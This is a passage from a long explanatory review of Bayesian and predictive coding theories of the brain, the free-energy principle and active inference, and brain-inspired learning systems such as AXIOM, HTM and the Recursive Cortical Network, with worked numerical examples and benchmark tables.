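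The size-weight illusion shows why Bayesian theories of perception can be hard to test. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Large things usually weigh more than small ones, so a prior that reflects this should make the larger object feel heavier. Researchers therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams explained it with a different Bayesian model, in which people have expectations about the objects' relative densities. Their explanation may be right, but if a theory can accommodate both an effect and its opposite, neither effect alone is much evidence for it.

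Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and that experiments can test the particular models but not the framework. This fairly describes much of science, but it also implies that "the brain is Bayesian" is not by itself a testable claim. A better reply is that researchers can fix the prior or the variances before they look at the behaviour they want to explain. Ernst and Banks did this with the variances. In 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli did something similar with a prior. They inferred from people's errors which angles those people expected lines to have, and found that these expectations matched the angles most common in photographs. The Bayesian hypothesis is well supported where experimenters can make such independent measurements, mainly in simple perception and movement, but it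 has much less support as an account of thought in general.

Even a perfect fit to behaviour would not show how the brain arrives at its answers, because a network that never computes a prediction error can also learn to give more weight to reliable signals. Researchers therefore have to look for prediction errors directly.

### The search for error neurons

Bastos and colleagues proposed a circuit for predictive coding that builds on the canonical microcircuit. In their scheme, pyramidal cells in the superficial layers, 2 and 3, send errors to the next area up, and pyramidal cells in the deep layers send predictions to the area below. This matches the anatomy well. Most fibres that run up the hierarchy start in the superficial layers and end in layer 4, while most that run down start in the deep layers and avoid layer 4. Electrical rhythms also tend to be faster in the superficial layers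 than in the deep ones.

If the theory is right, feedback should suppress the activity that it predicts. Bastos and colleagues cite an experiment by Shawn Olsen and colleagues, who used light to activate cells in layer 6 of the mouse's primary visual cortex. Responses to visual stimuli fell by 76% in the thalamus and by 80 to 84% in the cortex. The evidence is less clear for feedback from one cortical area to another, which suppressed activity in some experiments but in others excited cells as strongly as signals from lower areas did. The match with anatomy also doesn't establish that any particular cell signals errors. *Reflections on agranular architecture*, which extends the scheme to the motor cortex, acknowledges that its version was inferred from anatomy alone and that no recordings had sorted cells into those that carry estimates, errors and precisions.

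A prediction error can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. A neuron that normally fired quickly could signal a negative error by slowing down. Many cortical neurons fire too rarely for this, so the cortex may need separate cells for the two kinds of error. Positive error neurons would fire more when a stimulus was stronger than predicted, and negative error neurons when it was weaker. *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding*, published in 2025, describes a simulated circuit that computes both kinds of error using excitatory neurons and three known types of inhibitory neuron. The simulation shows only that cortical cells could compute errors this way.

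Several kinds of experiment have found responses that look like prediction errors. Harrison, Stephan and colleagues (2007), in *Extra-classical receptive field effects measured in striate cortex with fMRI*, scanned people watching scattered dots. The primary visual cortex responded less when the dots moved together, and so predictably, than when they moved in different directions. The dots were too far apart for two to fall in the same cell's receptive field, so the researchers attributed the difference to feedback from higher areas. Travis Meyer and Carl Olson found that cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a high-level visual area, responded much less to a familiar sequence of pictures than to an unexpected one.

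Missing stimuli make a cleaner test, because a cell cannot be responding to the physical properties of a sound that was not played. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* (2025) reports that some cells in the auditory cortex of rats fired when an expected sound was left out of a regular sequence. It also reports that other cells responded more to unexpected tones than to expected ones, which the researchers interpret as positive errors.

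Many of the earlier results have a simpler explanation. Neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, which is called adaptation, and an unexpected stimulus is often one that the animal has not encountered recently. In 2024 Jacob Westerberg and colleagues, including André Bastos, released a study of mice and monkeys that separated the effects of surprise from those of adaptation. They repeatedly showed the animals three identical images followed by a different one, so that the animals would come to expect the change. On rare trials the fourth image was the same as the first three, so it was unexpected but repeated. If early visual areas signal prediction errors, they should have responded strongly to this image. Instead, the response to it appeared mainly in higher areas, and early areas responded mainly to changes from one image to the next.

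A similar dispute concerns recordings from mice running through a virtual corridor. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues reported that some cells in the visual cortex fired strongly when the scenery stopped moving while the mouse was still running. They interpreted the firing as a signal of mismatch between what the mouse saw and what its movement should have led it to see. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem later obtained similar responses by stopping patterns that had never been linked to the mouse's running. The cells that responded tended to prefer slow-moving patterns. Muzzu and Saleem concluded that ordinary visual tuning, together with the general effect of running on the visual cortex, could explain the supposed error signals.

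Expectation can also increase a response. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* compares two brain-scanning experiments on an area that responds to faces. In one, which showed each face for three quarters of a second, the area responded less when people expected a face. In the other, which showed faces for a tenth of a second, it responded more when people were doing a task that involved faces. Timing or attention may explain the difference. Looking for a face is different from expecting one, and according to the theory, attention amplifies errors. But these explanations make predictive coding hard to refute, because a researcher can attribute a weaker response to a suppressed error and a stronger one to attention, or to a cell that carries the estimate instead of the error. To test the theory, researchers have to specify before the experiment what each group of cells should do.

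More than fifty researchers, including supporters of competing models, are working together to test whether the brain computes different kinds of prediction error in the same way. They are using OpenScope, a programme in which the Allen Institute in Seattle makes recordings proposed by outside scientists and shares the data. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025) sets out their plan to present mice and primates with three kinds of surprise: a stimulus that breaks a sequence, one that doesn't match the animal's own movement, and one that is expected but never comes. If all three engage the same cells and circuits, the idea of a common error computation gains support. If each has its own mechanism, the term "prediction error" may cover several different processes.

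The experiments could also show where the brain computes prediction errors. In cellular theories, such as Rao and Ballard's, some neurons only signal errors. In dendritic theories, a single pyramidal cell compares the prediction with the input, which arrive at different parts of its dendrites. If the dendritic theories are right, researchers might never find dedicated error neurons, even though the cortex constantly compares predictions with inputs.

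### Training a network with local signals

Engineers became interested in predictive coding partly because few neuroscientists think the brain can use backpropagation as computers do. As *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) explains, backpropagation adjusts each connection using the strengths of all the connections further along the network, and a synapse has no obvious way to access them. A predictive coding network adjusts each connection using information available at its two ends.

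Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, describe the usual procedure. Each layer's activity, h_l, gives rise to a prediction, μ_l+1, of the activity in the next. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors,

F = Σ ½(h_l − μ_l)²

a quantity that, with the precisions fixed at one, is a simple case of variational free energy, which the next section explains. To train a network to recognise pictures, the program fixes the first layer to a picture and the last layer to the correct label. It then lets the activities in between change until F stops falling, and only after that adjusts the connections. The predictions here run from the picture to the label, the opposite of Rao and Ballard's model, in which higher levels predict the image. After training, an ordinary pass from input to output gives the network's answer, just as in a network trained by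 backpropagation.

The berry's numbers also work for a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, the first connection is 3 and the second is 1. The hidden unit's activity is then 3 and so is the output, but the correct output is 5. When the program fixes the output at 5, the hidden activity settles at 4, leaving an error of 1 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output. Each connection changes in proportion to the error at the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. The first connection therefore changes by 1 × 1 = 1 and the second by 1 × 4 = 4. Backpropagation leaves the hidden activity at 3 and starts from the output error of 2, which gives changes of 2 and 6. Both methods strengthen both connections, but predictive coding does so in the ratio 1 to 4 and backpropagation in the ratio 1 to 3.

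In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding approaches backpropagation when the correct output only weakly influences the rest of the network. In the example, if the output error has a precision of 0.01, the hidden activity rises only to about 3.02, and the ratio becomes 1 to 3.02. Innocenti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network with no nonlinear units, the two methods also compute the same changes when the network is much wider than it is deep. A width of about 32 times the depth was enough at the start of training, but in large networks the match weakened as they learned.

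The method is less local than it seems, because the hidden unit in the example must receive the output's error multiplied by the strength of the second connection. Signals in a brain travel one way along a fibre, so this would require a separate return connection of equal strength. The learning rule can keep the two connections equal if they start out that way, but nobody has shown that the cortex has such matched pairs.

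Yuhang Song and colleagues, including Bogacz, argued in 2024 that predictive coding is most interesting when it differs from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In predictive coding, the activity first moves close to what the network should produce after learning, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ears are injured and it hears nothing, but it can still smell the fish. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

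Suppose one hidden unit links the sight of the river to the expected sound and smell, and every connection and activity starts at 1. Backpropagation weakens both the connection from the hidden unit to the sound and the connection from the sight of the river to the hidden unit, which the smell also depends on. For small changes to the connections, the expected smell falls by half as much as the expected sound. Predictive coding first lets the hidden unit's activity settle to two thirds. The smell is now stronger than the hidden unit predicts, so the connection to the smell grows, which offsets most of the effect of the weaker connection from the sight of the river. The expected smell falls by only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

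Song and colleagues reported that prospective configuration reduced interference between old and new learning, and helped networks that had to learn from few examples or from one example at a time, as animals often do. They also found that it matched the results of several experiments on learning in humans and rats better than backpropagation did. But the benefit comes from letting the hidden activity change. When predictive coding closely matches backpropagation, that activity hardly changes, so a network cannot get the full benefit of prospective configuration while reproducing backpropagation's results exactly.

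### How far the method scales

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) reported that a small image-recognition network trained by predictive coding performed almost identically to one trained by backpropagation. Predictive coding needed roughly a hundred times as much computation, because the network's activities had to settle again for every batch of images.

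Pinchetti and colleagues wrote faster software and compared the two methods on the same tests. They used increasingly deep networks and increasingly difficult datasets, from small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) to photographs in 200 categories (Tiny ImageNet). The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method.

| Network | Dataset | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
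|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| VGG-5 | CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| VGG-5 | Tiny ImageNet | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| VGG-9 | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| VGG-9 | Tiny ImageNet | 41.6% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 16.0% | 58.0% |

VGG and ResNet are standard designs for recognising images, and the numbers after their names indicate depth. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Predictive coding does as well as backpropagation with five layers, but it gets worse as layers are added, while backpropagation usually improves or holds steady. This is a serious limitation, because deep networks made backpropagation so useful.

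Most of the best results for predictive coding on the harder datasets came from "nudging", which moves the output slightly towards or away from the correct label instead of fixing it there, as the standard method does. On Tiny ImageNet, a five-layer network trained with standard predictive coding and squared errors throughout reached only 30% accuracy. Predictive coding resembles backpropagation when the hidden activities stay close to their starting values, and a small nudge keeps them there. Some of nudging's success may therefore come from giving up part of what makes predictive coding different from backpropagation.

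Predictive coding was slower too. On the smallest network, one pass through the training data took 1.94 seconds, compared with 1.82 for backpropagation. With a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, it took 54.6 seconds, compared with 7.6.

Pinchetti and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty of training deep predictive coding networks to the way errors spread. The error starts entirely in the last layer and has to spread back through the others. With the small steps that gave the best accuracy, the error in the first hidden layer could be about a million times smaller than in the last, so the early layers had almost no error to learn from. Larger steps spread the error more evenly but made the network less accurate.

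Innocenti and colleagues identified two further problems that arise as networks get deeper. F comes to resemble a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor, so the activities take many steps to reach the lowest point. The signals that pass from input to output also shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Their method, μPC, solves only the second problem, by scaling each layer's connections according to the network's width and depth. This was enough to train 128-layer predictive coding networks, which reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits in five passes through the data and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than fifteen. Settings that worked for a small network also worked for a large one, which saves much trial and error. But Pinchetti and colleagues had reached the same accuracy on both datasets with three hidden layers, so it is still unclear whether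 the extra depth will help with more difficult tasks.

Later attempts have made progress on one problem at a time. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) changed how the network weights its errors and updates its connections, and matched backpropagation with a ten-layer VGG network. In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) added connections that carry the output error straight to selected hidden layers. They too trained networks of up to 128 layers, but again only on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. These tests are tiny compared with training a large language model, which is done with backpropagation.

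Predictive coding does better against backpropagation when the task is to reconstruct an image than when it is to classify one. Pinchetti and colleagues trained small networks to compress and restore photographs of faces, and the best predictive coding version had less than half the error of backpropagation. Their networks could also memorise pictures and then fill in a missing bottom half. An ordinary classifier runs only from input to label, whereas a predictive coding network can start from any part of the data and settle on the rest. This is closer to what Rao and Ballard had in mind, and to how an animal recognises a fox from an ear above the grass.

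Some researchers think the comparison of speed is unfair, because engineers have spent decades adapting graphics chips and software to backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for building predictive coding into physical circuits, where the activities could settle without a program simulating each step. Neuromorphic chips might also suit it, because its learning rule is local. Better hardware could remove much of the extra computing time, but Innocenti and colleagues argue that the problems they found in deep networks would arise on any machine.

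## The free-energy principle and active inference

Predictive coding explains how a rat might judge the width of a berry, but not why it goes to fetch one. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed a theory that covers both. His free-energy principle is that living things keep a quantity called variational free energy low. In active inference, the theory of behaviour built on that principle, they do this by choosing actions as well as revising beliefs. Some supporters conclude that an agent needs no separate reward function, because its predictions already include its goals. If they are right, a copied cortex might not need drives from another source.

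### Variational free energy

In this theory the surprise of an observation o has an exact meaning. It is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's generative model gives to the observation. In the example of the fox, the rat's model predicts a rustle on 11.6% of evenings, so the surprise of a rustle is −ln 0.116, or 2.15. When p(o) is too hard to calculate, the rat can instead adopt an approximate belief, q(s), which assigns a probability to each hidden state s, and calculate the free energy:

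F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

E_q is an average over the hidden states, weighted by q, and p(o,s) is the model's joint probability of the observation and the hidden state. The average is practical to compute if q is simple enough, for instance if the hidden causes are independent under q.

F can never be less than the surprise. The joint probability p(o,s) equals p(s | o) × p(o), and p(o) doesn't depend on s, so it can come out of the average:

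F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is the surprise. The term before it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate belief is from the true posterior. It cannot be negative, because it is the negative of the average of ln[p(s | o)/q(s)], and that average is at most zero. This follows from the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1, so the average of the logarithm is never more than the average of p(s | o)/q(s) minus 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q equals the posterior.

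If the rat hears the rustle but still puts the probability of a fox at 2%, F is 2.26. If it raises the probability to 50%, F is 2.48. At the correct posterior, about 16%, F falls to 2.15, which is exactly the surprise. The rat can therefore find this posterior by adjusting its belief until F stops falling, without calculating p(o).

Predictive coding is a special case in which the noise follows a bell curve and the agent uses a single best guess. F then equals half the sum of the squared prediction errors, weighted by their precisions, plus a constant. For the berry at dusk, this sum is 2 when the estimate is 3 millimetres and falls to its minimum of 1 at 4 millimetres.

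Better beliefs can reduce F only to the level of the surprise. To reduce it further, the agent has to improve its model or change what it observes. In active inference, the agent changes what it observes by moving, and its motor commands are predictions of what it will sense. The rat's brain predicts the sensations of a paw that is already touching the berry, and reflexes move the paw until the sensations match.

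### The principle and the models built with it

Friston's general principle is about more than brains. He argues that anything that persists must have a boundary, which he calls a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside passes. Anyone who knew the exact state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. An animal's boundary consists roughly of its senses and muscles. Friston claims that the inside of any such system, whether a bacterium or a rat, will behave as if it held beliefs about the outside and were minimising free energy.

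A model built with the principle is much more specific. It has to list the hidden states, give the probabilities that link them to observations, and perhaps identify the neurons that do the calculation. The claim that early visual areas signal prediction errors is part of such a model. Westerberg and colleagues found that those areas responded mainly to changes in the image, which is evidence against the model but not against the principle.

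Critics complain that the principle is unfalsifiable, since a rat can be said to minimise free energy whether it forages or stays in its burrow, under a different model in each case. Friston agrees that it cannot be falsified. In a 2018 article he compared it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which does not predict a planet's path until someone supplies a formula for the forces. In his view, scientists can ask whether a given system conforms to the principle, and can test the models they build with it.

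This is a fair answer, but it sets a high standard. Physicists value Hamilton's principle because, given a short formula for each system, it yields exact and correct predictions. Models based on free energy have a much weaker record, as the search for error neurons shows. Byrnes argued in a 2023 essay that a principle that applies equally to bacteria and people is a poor starting point for understanding the human brain. He also finds a thermostat easier to understand as a feedback controller than as something that acts to fulfil its predictions. For engineering purposes he is probably right, because the principle does not specify which algorithm to write.

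Researchers also dispute whether the mathematics is as general as Friston claims. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest to which the principle might apply. They found that the required boundary and other conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, which excluded the asymmetric relationship between perception and action that is usual in living things. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, replied that these results were accurate but did not undermine the principle, in part because the critics had misinterpreted how free energy relates to surprise. In another reply, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out when a system with few direct connections between inside and outside has a Markov blanket. If such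 conditions matter, a system's persistence does not guarantee that the principle applies to it, and researchers have to check whether brains meet them.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that an agent that acts only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. In a 2012 discussion of this problem with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston answered that surprise depends on the agent's model. Animals expect to eat and to move about, so for them a dark room would become more and more surprising.

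To see what this answer assumes, it helps to work through how such an agent plans. The agent cannot calculate F for a plan, because F requires an observation and the outcome hasn't happened yet. It gives each plan a score, the expected free energy, and chooses the plan with the lowest:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

or, in symbols,

G = −E[ln q(s | o) − ln q(s)] − E[ln p*(o)]

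The averages are over the outcomes and hidden states the agent predicts if it follows the plan. Information gain is how much an outcome would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The prior preferences, p*(o), are probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes in advance, and they act as its goals.

Suppose the rat is in a dark burrow. If it stays, it will certainly find nothing. If it leaves, it is equally likely to find food or nothing. What it finds will reveal the hidden state, which is either a bush full of berries or a bare one. The rat's prior preferences are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for nothing.

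The rat learns nothing and gets nothing by staying, so the score for staying is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Leaving takes the rat from an even guess to certainty, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. The expected log preference for leaving is ½ ln 0.9 + ½ ln 0.1, or −1.20. The score for leaving is −0.69 + 1.20 = 0.51, and the rat leaves because this score is lower.

If the preferences are swapped, so that finding nothing gets 0.9 and finding food gets 0.1, staying scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Leaving still scores 0.51 because its two outcomes are equally likely, so the rat now stays in the dark.

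Both times, the rat predicted no food in the burrow and an even chance of food outside. Its behaviour changed because its preferences did, and prediction alone had not supplied them. The 0.9 is not a forecast either, since the rat knows that its chance of food is never better than 0.5. The rat has two different probabilities for the same outcome, and calling both of them expectations is misleading. Friston's answer solves the dark-room problem, but only by giving the animal a goal in the form of a probability.

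Information gain does supply one motive that doesn't depend on preferences. A rat that is indifferent between food and nothing scores 0.69 for staying and 0 for leaving, so it leaves. A rat that mildly prefers nothing, at 0.6, also leaves, because staying scores 0.51 and leaving scores 0.02. In this example, the rat stays only if its preference for nothing is above 0.8. But once the rat knows whether the bush has berries, it has nothing more to learn there, and only its preferences can determine whether it goes back.

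### Prior preferences and reward functions

A prior preference works much like a reward. In the original example, the log preference for food exceeds that for nothing by ln 9, or 2.20. Suppose a reinforcement learner receives a reward of 2.20 for food and zero for nothing, plus a bonus equal to its information gain. It earns nothing by staying and an average of 1.79 by leaving, of which 1.10 is reward and 0.69 is bonus. This advantage equals the difference between the scores of 2.30 and 0.51. Any ordinary table of rewards can be turned into preferences by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

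Reinforcement learning and active inference treat the strength of a goal differently. If a reinforcement learner has no curiosity bonus, doubling all its rewards does not change which plan is best. In active inference, preferences and information gain are in the same units, so stronger preferences reduce the influence of curiosity on the choice of plan. This gives a neat account of how an animal might balance exploring with eating. But reinforcement learning researchers often add curiosity bonuses, and an engineer who uses active inference still has to decide how strong the preferences should be.

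The theory does not specify where preferences should come from. Modellers usually write them by hand, and Friston attributes an animal's basic preferences to evolution. In some models the agent learns to prefer whatever it usually observes. This might explain why people like familiar food, but it also implies that a rat raised in a dark room would learn to like dark rooms. An engineer who switches from rewards to prior preferences changes the notation for a machine's drives but still has to choose them.

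### Where expected free energy comes from

The name "expected free energy" suggests that G is simply F applied to the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it is not. When an agent minimises F, the belief q is the one it holds after seeing the observation. The natural way to extend F to a plan would be to use the belief that the agent would hold after each possible outcome, and then take the average:

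E[ln q(s | o) − ln p*(o,s)]

Here p*(o,s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in. Expected free energy replaces q(s | o), the belief after the outcome, with q(s), the belief before it:

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p*(o,s)]

The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain. If p*(o,s) equals q(s | o) × p*(o), the natural extension reduces to minus the expected log preference. For the hungry rat, leaving the burrow then scores 1.20 instead of 0.51, and it would still leave. The indifferent rat would score 0.69 whether it left or stayed, so it would have no reason to go out. Millidge and his co-authors add that if the preferences enter the model in another way, information gain makes a plan's score worse, so the natural extension can discourage exploration.

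On this analysis, curiosity follows from the choice of formula, not from minimising free energy, as supporters often suggest. Millidge and his co-authors offer a replacement, the "free energy of the expected future", which measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. It keeps the information gain and has a clearer justification. In the dark-room example it gives the same scores as G, because each hidden state there leads to only one outcome.

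Friston and his collaborators have since derived G from the assumption that an agent that survives will come to occupy the states it prefers in the long run. In 2025 Bert de Vries and colleagues instead showed that planning with G amounts to minimising an ordinary variational free energy, provided the model includes extra priors that favour informative plans. This gives G a firmer mathematical basis, but part of the criticism still stands, because someone has to add those priors.

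### AXIOM

Most active inference models have handled small tasks, with hidden states the modeller chose by hand. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) tried to go further with *AXIOM*, a system that learns simple video games from pixels. They developed it at the company VERSES AI, where Friston was chief science officer. Alexander Tschantz, who co-wrote both mathematical critiques described above, helped design AXIOM.

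AXIOM has no neural network and does not use backpropagation. Its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in a few regular ways and occasionally affect one another. It represents this world with four linked mixture models, each of which explains its data as coming from a limited number of clusters:

- The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects. Each object is a blob with a position, a colour and a size.
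- The identity mixture model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one red ball applies to other red balls.
- The transition mixture model holds a shared list of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, each described by a linear equation.
- The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion comes next, and whether the player will gain or lose a point. It bases this on the object's position and speed, the nearest other object and the player's action.

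The system begins with few clusters and adds another when none of them explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames it tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merge if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well. Merging lets it generalise from a few separate events, such as a ball hitting the bottom of the screen in different places, to the rule that the player loses a point when the ball reaches the bottom. Without merging, the average score fell from 190 to 45 in the game Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

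AXIOM, the most developed active inference agent of recent years, chooses an action by simulating up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and taking the first step of the highest-scoring one. A sequence's score is the predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about how objects behave. The reward is the game's score, so AXIOM uses a reward function supplied from outside, as in reinforcement learning.

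Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created with the help of a language model. The games resemble Pong, Freeway and other classics, but use plain, single-coloured shapes. A player gains a point for each success, loses one for each failure, and has only 10,000 steps to learn. The researchers compared AXIOM with two leading deep-learning systems that learn from relatively little data. BBF learns directly which actions earn reward, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

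| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

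AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games, with very large leads in Gold and Hunt, and tied for the highest in two. Heins and colleagues write that it did as well as or better than the other two systems in every game, but its average was the lowest of the three in both Cross and Drive. The other systems still played at about chance level in some games after 10,000 steps, though the researchers confirmed that these systems improved with more training.

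As the last column shows, AXIOM scored higher without information gain in eight of the ten games. This is awkward for active inference, because information gain is what most clearly distinguishes the planner from ordinary reward-seeking. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that information gain draws the agent towards situations that are informative but lose it points. It did help in Bounce, and it might help over a longer period. Over 10,000 steps, though, most of AXIOM's advantage seems to come from its assumptions about objects.

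AXIOM is also small, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updated its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning took another quarter to half a second per step, so a full training run lasted about 30 minutes, the same as BBF's, while DreamerV3's took two and a half hours. Changing the shapes of the objects halfway through a game had almost no effect on AXIOM. Changing their colours made it treat the objects as new and relearn how they behaved, so its score dipped before recovering.

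AXIOM's main limitation is that people supplied the assumptions that let it learn so quickly. In most games it did even better when the researchers also told it the distance at which objects affect each other, which they had to set to suit the game. Gameworld fits these assumptions unusually well, since every object is a single block of colour and interactions are rare. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions, and say that future versions would have to discover them from data before the approach could handle Atari games or Minecraft. The cortex Byrnes imagines learns from scratch, so it would have to learn that the world contains objects.

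### What became of VERSES

VERSES made much larger claims for its technology than the results on Gameworld support. In December 2024 it announced that Genius, its main product, had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at the code-breaking game Mastermind. Mastermind is a weak test of general intelligence, because the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a short procedure in 1977 that always solves the standard game in at most five guesses. VERSES AI's *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026), an April press release, called AXIOM the world's first "digital brain". It announced a ten-year licence under which Prodigii, a software company, would pay $350,000 at the start and at least $125,000 a quarter. VERSES AI's *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026), also from April, reported that the company had built an active inference model of financial markets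 to help a client allocate its assets, but gave no performance figures.

VERSES AI (2026) had already announced in February that both its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons and that it was cutting costs. On 18 June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and operations. Friston resigned as chief science officer, the Prodigii licence ended after less than two months, and so did the work for the investment firm. By July the interim chief executive and the chief financial officer had also resigned, and VERSES AI (2026) warned that it might not find a deal that would keep it operating.

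The collapse is poor evidence against active inference, because a company can fail for many reasons unrelated to its science. The customers' brief interest is not good evidence that the method works, either. AXIOM's designers produced its published scores by testing it on games they wrote themselves. They have released the code for the system and the games, so other researchers can test AXIOM on problems its designers did not choose.

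## Systems built on cortical and Bayesian principles

AXIOM's built-in assumptions let it learn quickly. Other engineers have looked to the brain for assumptions that would help machines learn from little data. Their systems often needed far fewer examples than deep networks, but each worked on only a narrow range of tasks.

### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to turn his ideas about the cortex into software called Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). The first version was a hierarchy of Bayesian networks. Around 2010 Numenta replaced it with a model of the cells in a single layer of cortex. The new version copies two features of the cortex: only a small share of its neurons are active at any moment, and each pyramidal neuron has thousands of synapses, most of them too far from the cell body to make it fire.

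A typical HTM network has 2,048 minicolumns, each with 32 cells, and any one input activates about 40 minicolumns. Two unrelated inputs share an average of about 0.8 active minicolumns (40 × 40 / 2,048). The chance that they share 20 or more is less than one in a billion billion. The network can therefore recognise a pattern when half of it is missing, with almost no risk of confusing it with another.

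HTM's main task is to predict sequences. Suppose a network has to learn the sequences ABCD and XBCY. When it reaches C, it can predict the next letter only if it has kept track of the first. HTM does this by using different cells in the same minicolumns for "B after A" and "B after X".

When A arrives, its cells send signals to the distant synapses of certain B cells. If about 15 synapses on one stretch of dendrite are active together, they bring the B cell closer to firing without making it fire. This is how the network predicts B. When B arrives, it excites every cell in its minicolumns, but the cells that were closest to firing fire first and silence their neighbours. Those cells then prepare the C cells that belong to the same sequence, and these prepare the cells for D. If the network hasn't predicted B, all the cells in B's minicolumns fire at once when it arrives. The network learns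 by strengthening the synapses behind correct predictions and weakening those behind wrong ones, so it doesn't need backpropagation.

The share of active minicolumns in which no cell had predicted the input measures surprise on a scale from 0 to 1. Numenta used it to detect anomalies, such as a server that is about to fail. In 2015 Alexander Lavin and Subutai Ahmad released the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which has 58 data streams, including machine temperatures and demand for taxis in New York. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. HTM scored about 70, Twitter's detector 47 and a simple statistical method 40.

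HTM's lead was less secure than it appears from these numbers. Mikhail Smirnov, an outside programmer, entered a detector that scored 69.9. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised the benchmark's labels because the taxi data contained several unmarked days at least as unusual as the marked ones. In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins also tested HTM on forecasting taxi demand. They found it about as accurate as an LSTM (a network trained by backpropagation to handle sequences) and quicker to adapt when they altered the data.

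HTM never rivaled deep learning in vision or language. Numenta turned to using sparse activity to speed up ordinary neural networks, and in 2023 it began selling software that runs language models on standard processors. Meanwhile, Hawkins concluded that sequence memory was only part of what a cortical column does.

### The Recursive Cortical Network

George left Numenta in 2010 and co-founded Vicarious, whose best-known system reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites showed users to distinguish people from programs. He and his colleagues described this system, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), in *Science* in 2017. They took several ideas from the visual cortex, where many connections link cells that respond to neighbouring edges and many others run back from higher areas to lower ones. The visual cortex also seems to process an object's outline partly separately from its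 surface.

RCN is a generative model of how letters produce images. A letter consists of curves and corners, which consist of short pieces of edge. Each piece can shift slightly, but connections between neighbours make them shift together, so the letter can bend without breaking into pieces. To read a CAPTCHA, the program first works upwards from the edges to a list of possible letters. It then works back down from each candidate to find which edges it would explain, and chooses the set of letters that best explains the whole image. Because an edge generally belongs to only one letter, this step also separates overlapping letters.

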